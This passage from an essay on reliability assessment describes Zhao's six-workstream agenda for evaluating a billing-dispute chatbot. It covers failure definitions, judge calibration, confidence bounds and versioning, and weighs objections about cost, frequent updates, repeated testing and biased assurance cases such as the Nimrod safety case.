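Unlike an aircraft component, a chatbot has no fixed operating conditions, and its users decide what to ask. Zhao divides the assessment of such a service into six linked workstreams.

| Workstream | Main question | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who uses the service, and what counts as one demand and one failure? | A specification of the claim |
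| Operational profile | How often does each kind of request occur? | A dated profile that lists its gaps |
| Failures and judges | How severe is each failure, and how often are the judges wrong? | A scoring guide and a calibrated judge |
| Variation within a request | How do users phrase the same request, and how often does the service cope? | A model of that variation |
| Dependence | Which outcomes share a cause? | A statistical model and rules for collecting data |
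| Inference and reassessment | What does the evidence support, and for how long? | A versioned decision record |

The decision record brings the results together. In Zhao's example, a chatbot reads account summaries and policy documents, answers questions about bills and recommends when to involve a person. It cannot change an account. A demand is one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends when the chatbot answers or refers the customer to a person, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches its length limit. The record also states how to score each ending, which conditions the conversations share, when the next review is due and which changes require an earlier one.

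The service's version number covers the language model, the instructions it receives, the documents it can retrieve, its filters and its permissions. Zhao gives the scoring guide and the judge their own version numbers, because changing either can alter the measured failure rate even when the service stays the same. For example, if a new judge stops flagging vague answers, the rate may fall from 3% to 2% without any benefit to customers.

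In Zhao's hypothetical figures, the estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8%, below the 2.5% limit, but the upper bound is 2.9%. The evidence therefore does not support acceptance, though it also does not establish that the true rate exceeds the limit. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, lowering the upper bound to 2.5% would take about two and a half times as many independent conversations, because the margin above the estimate would have to shrink from 1.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

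Nobody has validated the agenda as a whole. Zhao proposes comparing its predictions with later failures and checking its intervals in controlled studies where researchers know the true risk. Another test is whether independent assessors who start from the same specification would count the same demands and failures. If not, their estimates may differ because they measured different things.

The agenda covers chatbots but not agents, which can also cause harm through intermediate actions. Even for a chatbot, accurate answers from the model do not establish the reliability of a service that also relies on document retrieval and human review. The model's requirement has to come from the requirement for the whole service, as with the underwater vehicle.

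### Objections and replies

Lifecycle assessment is expensive, and hazard studies need specialists, whom small companies may not have. Spending on assessment should therefore depend on the possible consequences of a failure. A factory that risks discarding a few good brackets may need only a page that records its definition of failure, its sample and its review date. Early analysis can also save money later. In the underwater example, the sonar reduced the number of objects needed to test the classifier from about 37,400 to 1,871, although the sonar also costs money to buy and test.

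Frequent updates are a more serious problem for language models. If people spend ten minutes reviewing each of 3,000 conversations, one assessment takes 500 hours. Repeating it for monthly updates would take 6,000 hours a year, about the working time of three or four people. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments, which should follow important changes rather than every release. But a company that buys access to a model may not know which changes are important. If it cannot stay on a fixed version, it has to admit that each update suspends its reliability claim until it has tested the new version.

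Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a version that should fail will pass by chance. Suppose a version just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the company tests it every month and makes only trivial changes, the version has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

Critics can also point out that a good process does not guarantee good performance, since a team may keep perfect records of how it labelled its data and still train a network that misses cracks. CICC provides no evidence that projects following its seven stages produce systems that fail less often. Process evidence is easiest to defend when it supports a particular assumption, such as that no bracket appears in both the training and test sets, but it cannot replace a measured failure rate where failures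 can feasibly be measured.

Another weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

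Listing assumptions as separate claims, as Dong and colleagues do, lets a reviewer challenge them, but the authors still choose which ones to list. A company can reduce the resulting bias by fixing the claim and its numerical limit before testing, and by paying someone independent to look for evidence against the claim. In Zhao's chatbot example, a company that chose its limit after seeing the upper bound could set it at 3%.
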